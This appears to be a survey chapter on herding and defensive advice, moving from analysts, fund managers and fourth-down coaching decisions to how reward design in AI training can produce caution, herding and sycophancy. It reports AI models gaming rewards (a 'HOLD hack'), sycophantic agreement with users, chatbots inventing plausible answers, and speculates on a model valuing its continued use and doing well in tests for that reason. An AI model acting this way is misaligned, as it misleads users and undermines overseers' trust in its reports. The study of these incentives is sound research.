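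Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026), in *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, compared two kinds of forecast by the same analysts for the same companies. The analysts reacted too little to news about earnings and too much to news about capital spending. The paper argues that people enjoy believing their information is better or worse than it is, but are less prone to this when being wrong would harm them more. A general tendency to herd or to exaggerate cannot account for both results. Reputation could explain them only if an analyst's standing depended on the two forecasts in different ways, which is possible because investors watch earnings closely.

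### What happens when reputations or rivals change

Researchers can learn more about motives when something changes an advisor's reputation but not her ability. Yan (2025), in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, used difference-in-differences to compare how behaviour changed after an award among stock analysts who won and runners-up of similar ability. This method removes the effects of permanent differences between the groups and of market events that affect both.

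In Yan's model, a high reputation reduces herding because it gives an advisor more confidence in her own signal and protects her if she turns out to be wrong. The model also predicts more herding when experts' information is highly correlated, as in Scharfstein and Stein's account. The results were broadly consistent with the model and count against the idea that people with high reputations are generally the most cautious because they have the most to lose. However, an award might also change other things, such as an analyst's access to company executives, so it does not perfectly isolate the effect of reputation.

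Changing jobs may have the opposite effect to winning an award. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports that analysts herd strongly after moving to a new employer, with no significant overall effect on their accuracy. The paper suggests that this may be because they are unfamiliar with their new workplace, though they also have a new evaluator to impress.

*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses mergers between brokerages, which reduce the number of analysts following a company. In its model of forecasting, the spread of forecasts should shrink as the number of forecasters grows if they want to be close to each other, and widen if they want to be different. The mergers gave strong evidence of an incentive to herd. This appears to conflict with the Bernhardt test, but the two methods measure different things. Analysts could have some incentive to herd and still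 publish forecasts that are too extreme if overconfidence pushes them further the other way. The merger result also depends on the model describing analysts' behavior well.

Analysts seem to herd more in their recommendations to buy or sell shares than in their earnings forecasts. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that share prices react more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves towards it. They conclude that investors recognise herding and discount it. Analysts were more likely to herd if they worked at larger brokerages or followed shares on which opinions already agreed. No single figure later proves a recommendation right or wrong, which may make conformity safer. But price reactions cannot easily separate the two kinds of herding, because investors would also learn less from a recommendation that sensibly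 took account of earlier ones.

In some cases, analysts clearly copy others for their information. Peyravan, Rountree and Sivaramakrishnan, in *Balancing Act*, studied companies that had borrowed from banks that employ analysts. After a loan, analysts at other firms moved their forecasts towards those of the lender's analysts, who probably knew more. The copying analysts' forecasts became more accurate, though share prices reacted less to them.

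*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2020) reports randomised experiments on Estimize, a website where professionals and students forecast company earnings. The experiments varied whether users could see other people's forecasts. Seeing them made individual forecasts more accurate but made the average forecast less accurate, because it reflected less of each user's private information. Many users were not professional analysts and had little career at stake, so this loss of accuracy can occur without reputational motives.

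### Fourth downs and defensive decisions

Forecasts are easy to check, so they provide little evidence on safe advice. Fourth-down decisions in American football are a closer match. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. On the fourth, it can kick, usually either to give up the ball far from its own goal line or to try for three points. It can also "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, everyone sees the failure and the other team gets the ball at that point on the field. After a kick, nobody learns whether going for it would have worked.

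Romer (2006), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, used play-by-play records from three professional American football seasons to estimate how much each position on the field was worth. On the 1,068 fourth downs where he estimated that going for it was better, teams kicked 959 times. Yam and Lopez (2019), in *What Was Lost?*, compared similar situations in later seasons and estimated that bolder choices would have won a team about 0.4 more games a year.

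Both estimates depend on how accurately the researchers can value a position. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023) found in *Analytics, Have Some Humility* that a few thousand past games leave much more uncertainty about the best choice than popular analyses suggest. Many of the kicks may therefore have been reasonable, but imprecise estimates alone do not explain why coaches erred so often by kicking.

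None of these studies measured whether coaches feared blame, so coaches may instead have misjudged the odds or disliked risk for its own sake. They have gone for it on fourth down much more often in recent years, as teams hired statisticians and broadcasters began to show the estimated odds. Coaches could have learned that they had been wrong, or the published odds could have given them an excuse for failure, since a failed attempt no longer looks unconventional when the coach followed a well-known model.

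Researchers have asked managers and physicians directly about fear of blame. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2019), in *C. Y. A.*, surveyed 950 managers in a public administration about defensive decisions, which protect the decision-maker even though another option would be better for the organisation. The managers said about a quarter of their most important decisions were defensive. Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 specialist physicians in Pennsylvania, where malpractice insurance had become expensive, and 93% said they practised defensive medicine. Most said they ordered unnecessary tests or referrals, and 42% had restricted their practice, for example by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients with complex problems.

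Self-reports show that people know they protect themselves, but they don't show how much better the other option would have been. People may also misremember their motives or be reluctant to admit them. The Pennsylvania doctors were worried about lawsuits, which can ruin a doctor even when nobody doubts their skill. Their behaviour shows that visible failures make people cautious, but it doesn't test the career wedge, where the loss comes from what a failure suggests about ability.

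### How well the predictions hold up

The link between an insecure position and conformity has the widest support, appearing among analysts, fund managers and economists. Yan's comparison of award winners with runners-up makes the link harder to attribute to differences in ability. Experience had no effect in Germany, which suggests that the link depends on how employers treat junior staff. The prediction that advisors hide evidence more often when the prevailing view is strong has the best causal support, but this comes from one laboratory design and the effect was moderate.

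The evidence that professional forecasters herd on average is much weaker. Once researchers allow for shared information, numerical forecasts more often err by being too far from the consensus, and overconfidence explains some of that error at least as well as reputation does. This is consistent with the finding that junior analysts conform more than senior ones, since both groups could exaggerate their differences from the consensus, with juniors exaggerating less.

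Evidence on safe advice is plentiful but indirect. Coaches, managers and doctors often choose options that expose them to less blame, but no study described here varies only whether an evaluator can see the outcome of the rejected option. An experiment with the coloured balls could do this by hiding the core whenever the reporter says "blue".

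## What changes when the reward is a training signal

An AI advisor can learn from outcomes without anybody forming an opinion of its ability. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a model answers a question, a program computes a reward from the answer and the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that it gives well-rewarded answers more often. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Amit Levy, 2025) describes a common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model produces several answers to the same question, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards for the group more likely and the others less likely. If one of 32 answers to a hard mathematics problem is correct, the model becomes much more likely to reason in the way that produced it. Afifi and colleagues used GRPO with eight forecasts per question and set the reward for each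 forecast to one minus its Brier penalty.

The investment officer hid her doubts because she could foresee what the committee would think. A model could learn to do the same without foreseeing anyone's reaction, because training reinforces habits that increase its reward. Whether it learns the officer's habits therefore depends on how the reward is calculated, especially on whether anyone infers the advisor's ability from the result.

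### Nobody infers ability from a Brier score

Suppose an advisor believes that a deal has probability p of being good, and states the probability r. The expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term on the right depends only on how uncertain the deal is. The second is the added penalty for stating something other than p. An advisor who believes 55% has an expected penalty of 0.2475 for saying so and 0.27 for saying 70%. These figures are the same whether everyone else believes 70% or 10%.

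The formula doesn't include beliefs about the advisor, so there is no career wedge. The same is true when a program rewards the model with the profit or loss from an action. If possible gains and losses are equal, the best cutoff remains a 50% chance of success however selective the model becomes. Holmström's manager had to keep raising his cutoff because his employers kept revising what they inferred from a success or failure.

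A Brier score also prevents the herd that formed in the two-signal model. There, the second advisor hid a bad signal by agreeing with the first. With a Brier score, she would do best to report her true estimate of 55%, and a third advisor could infer her signal from it.

Some outcome rewards are not proper scoring rules. Suppose an AI model can answer only "good" or "bad", and receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The officer's evidence gives the popular deal a 63% chance of being good, so the model would receive more on average by answering "good". An advisor in the cheap-talk model makes the same choice when the evaluator takes her reports at face value. The AI model's answer leaves out its uncertainty even though nobody is judging its ability, because the best answer under this reward depends only on which outcome is more likely.

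A training algorithm can also remove the incentive for honest forecasts that a proper scoring rule creates. The original version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. Consider an event with a 60% chance and a model whose forecasts cluster around 60%. If the event happens, a forecast of 61% scores 0.016 better than one of 59%. If it doesn't, the lower forecast scores 0.024 better. The smaller margin occurs more often, so the two effects cancel and the forecasts stay near 60%. Dividing by the spread makes the margins equal, so the more frequent outcome has the larger total effect and the forecasts drift towards 100%.

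This derivation assumes that the forecasts in a group are close together, but it agrees with a finding Levy cites from Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec (2025) that removing the division improves calibration. In a note added in October 2026, Levy wrote that keeping the division had weakened the thesis's results from outcome-based training. An observer who saw only the extreme forecasts might have thought the model was trying to stand out.

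### When mistakes cost more than successes earn

Caution can come from the size of the penalties alone. Suppose a successful risky recommendation earns 1, a failed one costs k and safe advice earns 0. The risky recommendation is worth making only if its chance of success exceeds

k / (1 + k).

If the penalty for failure is twice the reward for success, the cutoff is a two-thirds chance of success. A model trained this way would turn down deals with a 60% chance, much as an advisor with career concerns does.

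A 67% cutoff is a mistake only if the penalties don't match the client's possible gains and losses. It suits the pension fund, which could gain $10 million or lose $20 million. But a client with equal possible gains and losses would miss every deal with a chance of success between 50% and 67%.

The same issue arises when a model must either answer a question or admit that it doesn't know. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess can only raise the model's score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that common training objectives encourage guessing for similar reasons. They propose that model tests include a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The penalty is 2 points for a target of two-thirds and 9 points for a target of 90%.

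Training a model to use such targets has proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that earlier training methods with a fixed penalty also fix the model's risk tolerance, regardless of what a user needs. Another method put the target in the prompt, but its developers reported that the model did not learn to adjust its behavior to the target. The 2026 paper proposes a training method intended to solve this problem.

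Developers already adjust penalties to discourage safe answers. Afifi and colleagues give their model a reward of 0.55 when it submits no forecast. An honest forecast has an expected reward of at least 0.75, so the model does better on average by forecasting honestly than by submitting nothing.

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, trained a model to rate shares on a five-step scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy". In an early version, they added an explicit penalty for the "HOLD hack", in which the model says "hold" although the share's movement warranted buying or selling. In their training labels, the right answer is "hold" 38% of the time, one of the two buy ratings 47% and one of the two sell ratings 15%. Such a penalty might be necessary because, if a mistaken "hold" carried no penalty, a model that had learned nothing about shares could score 0.38 per question by always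 saying "hold". Under the final version's rewards, any other fixed answer would lose points on average.

In that version, a mistaken "hold" loses between 1 and 1.5 points. Always saying "hold" loses 0.33 points per question, while always saying "buy" loses only 0.06. However, the paper's text and its table of rewards are inconsistent about whether a false "buy" or a false "sell" has the larger penalty. If the table's rows and columns are swapped, the two strategies score about the same. The answer an uninformed model learns to give therefore depends on the penalties and on how common each label is.

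### When the reward includes the popular view

A developer might not want a model to make wild forecasts, and could add a penalty for departing from a consensus forecast c. If the penalty is the squared distance from c, multiplied by a weight λ, the best report is

(p + λc) / (1 + λ).

With a belief of 30%, a consensus of 70% and a weight of 0.5, the model's reward is highest when it outputs 43%. The economist also shaded her growth forecast towards the public's expectation, but she had a reason to shade differently when her evaluator corrected for it. The model's reward doesn't change when a reader makes a correction, so anyone who knows c and λ can recover the original 30%, but a user who knows neither, or who receives only a yes or no, can't. With a belief of 45%, the model would output 53%, which is enough to reverse a decision that depends on whether a deal is more likely good than bad.

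This result is a derivation, and none of the training runs described in this section included an explicit penalty of this kind. But a related penalty is common. Xiao and colleagues penalise their model for moving away from its version before reinforcement learning. If that version tended to repeat common opinion, the penalty would help preserve the tendency.

A developer can go further and use the consensus as the correct answer. Levy did this with the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on the prediction market Polymarket. Models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters read a short news summary for each question and received a higher reward the closer their forecasts were to the market price. After training, their forecasts were closer to the price on average than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model.

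Prices were used because single outcomes are a noisy guide to probabilities. The right forecast for rolling a six is one in six, but a forecast of zero earns a higher reward in five rolls out of six. Estimating the probability of an even-odds event with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 100 outcomes, while a price from a well-informed market gives an estimate immediately.

Levy tested the effect of this noise with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One group of models earned rewards for getting close to the right answer. A second group was rewarded the same way, but a computer first replaced the right answer with 100 or 0 at random, using the answer as the percentage chance of 100. A third group earned rewards only for using the right format. The models gave the right answer about 75% of the time in the first group, 65% in the second and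 67.5% in the third, so the noisy rewards were no better than rewards with no information about the answer.

When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real events, the models came to forecast 50% on every question. Levy attributes this to noise, although it resembles extreme caution. Dividing by the spread of rewards does not obviously explain the result, because that alone would tend to push forecasts towards 0 or 100%.

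A model trained on market prices learns to predict the price from the information it is given. If the market has already taken all of that information into account, the model loses nothing and avoids the noise. But suppose the model had the officer's month of work and the market did not. The model would still give 80%, because that is the price, although the evidence supports 63%. It would also learn any systematic errors in the market's prices, and Levy's measure of success could not reveal them, since a forecaster who was right when the market was wrong would get a worse score.

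Giving a model the market price as an input is different from treating that price as the correct answer. Afifi and colleagues hid prices during training because models that could see them converged on the crowd's forecast. This convergence is statistical herding, which is often sensible. If the reward still depends on the outcome, a model that adds information the market has missed can earn more than one that repeats the price.

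### Options the model stops trying

Feedback can also make a learner cautious when it arrives only for actions the learner takes. Suppose a risky action wins 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 otherwise, so that it earns 0.2 per attempt on average. A learner starts from zero and gives up for good as soon as its total is negative. Let h be the probability that the total ever falls one point below its starting level. It falls at once with probability 0.4. Otherwise it rises by one point, and would then have to fall by one point twice, so

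h = 0.4 + 0.6h².

The relevant solution is two-thirds, so two in three learners abandon an action worth taking. They never detect the mistake because they have stopped collecting evidence about the action.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a hot one, or on a cold one. They show that learning from experience is biased against both risky and unfamiliar options, even if the learner doesn't dislike risk. Slower learning reduces the bias, but the learner also takes longer to abandon bad actions. A learner that waited until it had lost five points would abandon the good action only 13% of the time. But it would make 25 attempts on average, instead of five, before giving up on an action that lost 60% of the time.

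A learner can come to underestimate an option without giving up on it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which an option is worth zero on average, with a standard deviation of one. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average of those results was positive, but only once more if it was negative. The learner's estimate is the mean of all the results it has seen. Across learners, this estimate averages −0.14, and 59% of them end up with a negative one. The estimates are too low on average because ten more tries dilute a lucky start, while one more try does little to correct an unlucky start.

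Learners who use Bayes' rule do better because their beliefs are right on average. But Denrell proves that in a standard case most of them still underestimate the option, while a minority overestimate it enough to balance the average.

Simple learning algorithms can turn this bias into a strong preference for safety. An epsilon-greedy algorithm usually takes the action with the best record and occasionally takes one at random. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, such an algorithm almost always ends up choosing a guaranteed payoff over risky ones with the same average. In simulations where the safe payoff also varies a little, the preference for it is weaker but remains.

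The hot stove effect and the career wedge both depend on the fact that nobody sees what an untried action would have achieved. But the wedge comes from what an evaluator concludes about the advisor, while the hot stove effect comes from the learner's own lack of data. The hot stove effect cannot arise in ordinary forecasting, where the outcome, such as an election result, becomes known whatever the model predicted. It could affect a model that recommends experiments or treatments and learns only from the ones people carry out.

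Researchers have seen something similar in trained language models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained small models on a game in which a player repeatedly chooses among five options with unknown average payoffs. Some models learned from a reward based on the payoffs. Others earned a reward for making the same choice as UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to the score of options it has seldom tried. The researchers then tested a 7-billion-parameter model in 64 games of 300 rounds:

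| Player | Average payoff per round | Games in which it never chose the best option from round 150 on |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.79 | 0% |
| Model trained on payoffs | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| Model trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 9.4% |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 4.7% |
| Always choosing the best record so far | 1.01 | 25% |

Training raised average payoffs but also made the model more likely to abandon the best option. The model trained to match UCB usually wrote out a slightly different formula than UCB's. UCB's bonus for a neglected option keeps growing as the game goes on, so the algorithm eventually tries the option again. In the model's version, the bonus depends only on how often the model has tried that option. It doesn't grow while the option is neglected, so an unlucky start can rule the option out for good.

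The percentages are small, and 4.7% is three games out of 64. The experiment shows that training can make a model give up too early, but not that it makes a model prefer safe options, because all five options were equally variable.

Models without such training can have nearly the opposite fault. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models chose repeatedly between two equally good options. At settings with little randomness, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after only about 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. A learner that ignores losses will not abandon a risky action too soon, but it may keep choosing a bad one.

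Showing a model the results of options it rejected may not fully stop it from repeating its earlier choices. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) reports an experiment in which a language model saw the results of both the option it chose and the one it rejected. The model learned more when its chosen option did better than expected and when the rejected option did worse, which would help keep it choosing the same option.

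### Pessimism when the record is fixed

Offline reinforcement learning trains a model on a fixed record of past decisions, without letting it try anything new. This reverses the problem, because nothing can reveal that the model has overestimated an action until it goes into use. When a model acts for itself during training, it keeps taking the actions it overestimates, and the results soon reveal the error.

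Choosing the action with the highest estimate is therefore risky. If ten actions are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of 0.25, the highest estimate will average about 0.38. The learner would then recommend a worthless action as though it had positive value.

Designers often respond by making the learner deliberately pessimistic, for instance by having it judge each action on a cautious lower estimate of its payoff. Suppose past advisors took a conventional action 400 times, with an average payoff of 0.10, and an unusual one 16 times, with an average of 0.30. If individual payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the standard errors are 0.05 and 0.25. Subtracting two standard errors from each average leaves 0 for the conventional action and −0.20 for the unusual one, so the learner recommends the conventional action.

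Pessimism is a reasonable way to handle poor evidence, but it also passes the habits of earlier advisors on to the model. If human advisors avoided an action to protect their reputations, the record will contain few examples of it, and a pessimistic learner will rate it lower because of this scarcity. The link to reputation is an inference, and the learner would rate the action lower even if the advisors had avoided it for good reasons.

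### Copying cautious advisors

Models can also learn caution from people more directly. Developers often train a model to imitate examples of good work before using rewards. A model that perfectly copied the advisor described earlier, who withheld 37% of worthwhile projects, would withhold the same projects even though it had no career to protect.

Imitation can even exaggerate the habit. Suppose that among cases that look alike to the model, human advisors recommended the risky action 30% of the time. A model that learned these frequencies would also recommend it 30% of the time and would match the human advice in 58% of cases. If the model earned a point for each match, it would do best never to recommend the risky action, since it would then match in 70% of cases. Chen and colleagues observed a similar exaggeration in their game. As a game goes on, UCB mostly chooses the option with the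 best record, so their model could earn most of its reward by choosing that option and neglecting the rarer exploratory choices.

Later training on outcomes might correct the model's caution, but only if the model sometimes recommends the risky action. If it does so in 1% of its answers and GRPO compares eight answers at a time, about 92% of groups will contain no risky answer. When all eight answers recommend the same action and earn the same reward, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from.

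Training can pass on human habits that are not cautious. Xiao and colleagues deliberately included more buy ratings than sell ratings in their training labels, partly to reflect analysts' established practice. Their model also learned from recommendations by two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini. Advisors trained on the same models' recommendations would probably share some errors, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

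### Who decides whether a model stays in use

Developers do judge ability from results when they decide which version of a model to keep. Denrell and March argue that competitive selection, like learning, is biased against risky and unfamiliar options. Suppose a developer tests each version on ten recommendations and discards it if more than half fail. A version that makes risky recommendations with a 60% chance of success has about a 17% chance of being discarded in each test, and only about 40% of such versions would survive five tests. A version that always gives safe advice passes every time because it has no visible failures.

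This result depends on the developer removing the worst versions. A developer who kept only the best of many versions would tend to favour bold ones that had been lucky, as happens on leaderboards.

Developers also have career concerns. A company whose model recommends a disastrous investment may lose customers, while few people will notice a good investment that the model failed to mention. The company therefore has a reason to prefer safe advice even when its customers would be better off taking more risk. It can pass this preference on to the model by raising the penalty for failure, writing cautious instructions or releasing the most cautious version. The company's concern for its reputation would then make the model act as though it had a reputation of its own to protect.

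A model would itself have career concerns only if its choices depended on what people will conclude about its ability. Training on separate questions does little to encourage such concerns. The forecasters trained by Levy and by Afifi and colleagues received a separate reward for each question and none for remaining in use.

Training over a longer period could change this. Suppose a model advises the same client many times and its reward is the total profit from its advice. The client dismisses it after any failed recommendation, because she concludes that it is unreliable. If a risky recommendation earns 1 or loses 1, and keeping the client is worth V in future rewards, the model should recommend the risky action only if its chance of success exceeds

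(1 + V) / (2 + V).

The cutoff is 50% when V, the value of the future, is 0, and 75% when V is 2. The reward has no term for reputation, but the model still has an incentive to protect its reputation because the client's opinion determines whether it can earn more reward.

To act on a concern with staying in use after training, a model would have to value its continued use for some reason beyond the reward for the current task. It would also have to know which results its developers see and predict how they would interpret them. Selection could favour such a model because it would take care to do well in tests. This argument is also an inference, and none of the training studies described above looked for such behaviour.

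An experimenter could test for career concerns by telling a model in some cases that its developers will see the result of its advice, and in others that they will not, while keeping the client's stakes the same. If the model's caution came only from uneven penalties or from imitating people, its advice should stay much the same. More cautious advice when the model was told that its developers would see the result would be evidence of career concerns, but not conclusive evidence, because human advisors also become more cautious when they are watched, and the model could have copied this from them.

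## AI systems rewarded for looking reliable

The pension fund may not learn for five years whether a purchase was good, and a developer can't wait that long to train a model. Other questions, such as which career to choose, never get a clear outcome. Developers therefore often ask a person or another model to judge the answer. The reward then depends on the judge's opinion of the advisor's work, which a Brier score had made unnecessary.

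### Judging advice against a private opinion

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied firms that rely on a supervisor's judgment of a worker instead of a measured result. A manager asks a worker to investigate a quantity the manager wants to estimate. The worker earns a reward if his report is close enough to the manager's own estimate, as de Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013) summarise the arrangement in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*. This is a sensible way to encourage effort, because careful work brings the worker closer to the truth and so, on average, closer to a manager who is roughly right.

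The arrangement fails when the worker can find out what the manager thinks. The economist's analysis again points to 4% growth, but now it has a standard error of one percentage point and there is no public forecast to start from. Her manager has a private estimate with a standard error of two points. She hears a rumour that his estimate is 2%, and such rumours are typically off by about one point. The best forecast of growth gives her analysis 83% of the weight and the rumour 17%, which makes 3.67%. The best forecast of the manager's estimate reverses the weights, which makes 2.33%. If he pays her for being close to his view, she reports 2.33%.

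Without the rumour she would report 4% either way, because her best guess of his estimate would be the same as her best guess of growth. A manager should therefore hide his opinion until the report is in. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a blog post about Prendergast's paper, points out that real managers with yes-men usually reveal their opinions first, and suggests that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. People who consult chatbots also tend to reveal their opinions, often in the question itself.

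Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. A developer who trains an AI system only through rewards cannot give them up, so the design of the reward matters more.

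### How human preferences produce agreement

The best-known way to train a model on people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two answers to the same question. Developers train a preference model to predict those choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that the preference model scores highly.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, connected this method to sycophancy, the habit of matching a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. They found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In existing comparison data, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Training against a preference model also sometimes made answers less truthful.

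A mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this from the comparison data, through a biased reward, to the trained model. The usual training objective subtracts a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the model's earlier version. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

exp(difference in reward / β).

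If raters choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and a preference model that fits their choices gives that answer an extra reward of log 1.5. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the model's odds of giving the agreeable answer by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. A model that agreed with users half the time before training would agree 88% of the time after it.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) looked for sycophancy at each stage of training, using 13 saved versions of models from five families. Every version with further training dropped answers when a user objected, which models trained only to predict text rarely did. When the objection named an alternative, most of the further-trained versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, which is hard to explain as a sensible response to new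 evidence. But the later stages include training on example answers as well as on preferences, so preference comparisons are probably not the only cause. Yao and colleagues also distinguish a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin.

Feedback from ordinary users can have the same effect as feedback from paid raters. Cheng and Reshidi note that OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025, and that the company partly blamed the weight it had given to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

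There is strong evidence that AI assistants tend to side with users, but the size of the effect depends on the measure. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ways of measuring sycophancy and finds that researchers do not test whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

### A company that wants to look as good as its advertising

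A company's concern for its reputation could produce sycophancy even if nobody rewarded agreement. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, a company advertises how reliable its assistant is on one topic, such as mathematics, and a user asks about another. She doesn't know whether the assistant is equally reliable on her topic, but the company knows that the assistant is less reliable there. Before any questions arrive, the company sets a policy for turning the assistant's best estimates into answers, much as a developer does in training, and the user knows the policy. She may check an answer, and checking reveals the truth.

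Suppose a shop owner thinks her shop is worth $200,000, with a standard deviation of $50,000, and the assistant's evidence, taken alone, points to $300,000. In an illustration in the paper, an assistant as good as advertised would give its own evidence 97% of the weight and answer $297,000. The actual assistant's evidence deserves only 30% of the weight, so its honest estimate is $230,000.

The company wants the user to be as confident as possible that the assistant is as good as advertised, so it maximises the expected logarithm of the odds she gives to that. Cheng and Reshidi's reasoning is that a user gathers evidence with each question and leaves once she is convinced that the assistant falls short. Let t be the distance between her belief and the honest estimate, r the distance between her belief and the answer, and α the chance that she checks. The company's loss is then

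D(answers, advertised answers) + D₀ E[α] + E[α(r − t)²] / 2v.

The first part measures how far the overall distribution of the assistant's answers differs from the distribution for an assistant as good as advertised. The second is the damage from checking answers even when they are honest, because honest answers tend to miss the truth by more than the advertised assistant's would. D₀ is the average damage per check. The third is the further damage when the company has moved an answer away from the honest estimate. The variance that would remain in an estimate of the advertised quality is v.

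Better evidence justifies bolder estimates, so the first part gives the company a reason to exaggerate. If the user checks every answer with the same probability, the best policy multiplies the distance t by a constant factor greater than one:

| Share of answers she checks | Factor | Answer about the shop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | $254,000 |
| A quarter | 1.19 | $236,000 |
| All | 1.06 | $232,000 |

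Checking more often reduces the exaggeration but never removes it.

People may instead accept an answer that fits what they already thought and check one that surprises them. Every check is bad for the company, so it has a reason to give unsurprising answers. The trade-off between avoiding checks and doing well on them is easiest to see when the advertised assistant is almost perfect. The company then wants to minimise the chance of a check multiplied by the average squared error a check would reveal.

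Suppose the shopkeeper checks 20% of answers that match her own valuation, and two percentage points more for each $10,000 of difference. She would check the honest answer of $230,000 with probability 26%, and its typical error is about $41,800. An answer of about $223,000 lowers the chance of a check to 24.5% and raises the typical error only to about $42,500. This answer is the best one for the company, and it is sycophantic because it falls between her valuation and the honest estimate.

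When the advertised assistant is imperfect, the company still gains something from bold answers. Cheng and Reshidi prove that sycophancy appears if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than others. In their example with the 97% and 30% weights, users never check an answer that matches their belief, and the chance of a check rises towards a quarter as answers become more surprising. The company then shifts about 85% of its answers towards the user's belief and exaggerates the most surprising ones.

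Checking surprising answers more often is not always rational. A user who only wants an accurate estimate has less reason to check them, because they are more likely to come from a reliable assistant. But if her employer will blame her for an error only when she departs from the usual course, she should check the answers that tell her to depart from it. Her career concerns could then make the assistant sycophantic.

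The model also predicts that sycophancy varies by topic. It is weaker when the assistant is nearly as reliable as advertised, because there is little unreliability to hide. It is also weaker when the assistant knows almost nothing, because its honest answers would all be close to the user's belief and so reveal how little it knows. Cheng and Reshidi cite evidence that language models more often accept a false claim from a self-described expert in international law than from one in elementary mathematics. The theoretical model could explain this, but a simpler possible explanation is that language models are more certain about elementary mathematics.

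### Two chatbots and a judge

Hörner and Onuchic apply their contest between two speakers to chatbots. One chatbot has the source or tool needed to answer a question, and the other can only invent something plausible. Each earns a reward if a human judge picks it as the informed one.

Suppose the true answer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the judge has a private hunch that is never off by more than 25 points. She rejects any answer more than 25 points from her hunch, so the true answer always passes. An invented answer of 50 passes half the time, but an invented 100 passes only a quarter of the time because fewer hunches fall within 25 points of it. If invented answers are as spread out as true ones, she has no reason to find either more credible when both pass.

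If she then tosses a coin, an invented 50 wins 25% of the time and an invented 100 wins 12.5%. The uninformed chatbot does best by staying near the middle, where its answers are most likely to seem plausible. Hörner and Onuchic call this pandering. The judge can remove the incentive by favouring more extreme answers in ties. If an invented 50 that passes wins 42% of the time, and an invented 100 that passes wins 83% of the time, each wins about 21% overall. She can set the odds so that every invented answer in between also wins about 21% overall.

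The uninformed chatbot then has no reason to avoid any answer, and in equilibrium its made-up answers have the same distribution as the truth. The informed chatbot does best to tell the truth, because a false answer might fail the judge's test and has no offsetting benefit. The judge picks correctly 79% of the time and never has to choose an answer that she finds less credible. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other procedure, including a longer debate, would do better.

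Some pandering returns when the judge trusts one chatbot more than the other from the start. If the judge is initially 60% sure that a particular chatbot is the informed one, but it is actually uninformed, it invents only answers between about 17 and 83. Its less trusted rival, when uninformed, uses the whole scale. Invented answers also stay toward the middle if true answers rarely lie near the ends. The informed chatbot still tells the truth in both cases. The proof extends to two partly informed chatbots if the weaker one has a degraded version of the stronger one's evidence, but not if their evidence comes from independent sources.

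### Which arrangement each model resembles

Cheng and Reshidi find that honesty is never the best policy, while Hörner and Onuchic find that competition can sustain it. The findings differ largely because the models are about different people.

| | Cheng and Reshidi | Hörner and Onuchic |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | One assistant with its advertised reliability | Two chatbots with each other |
| Reward | The user's confidence in the assistant | Being picked by the judge |
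| Evaluator's evidence | A prior belief, and the truth if she checks | A rough private hunch |
| Who chooses the answers | A company that commits to a policy | Each chatbot, knowing whether it is informed |
| Who distorts | The assistant that falls short of its advertising | The uninformed chatbot |

In both models, an advisor distorts its answers to hide a weakness. Cheng and Reshidi assume, rather than derive, that an assistant as reliable as advertised reports honestly.

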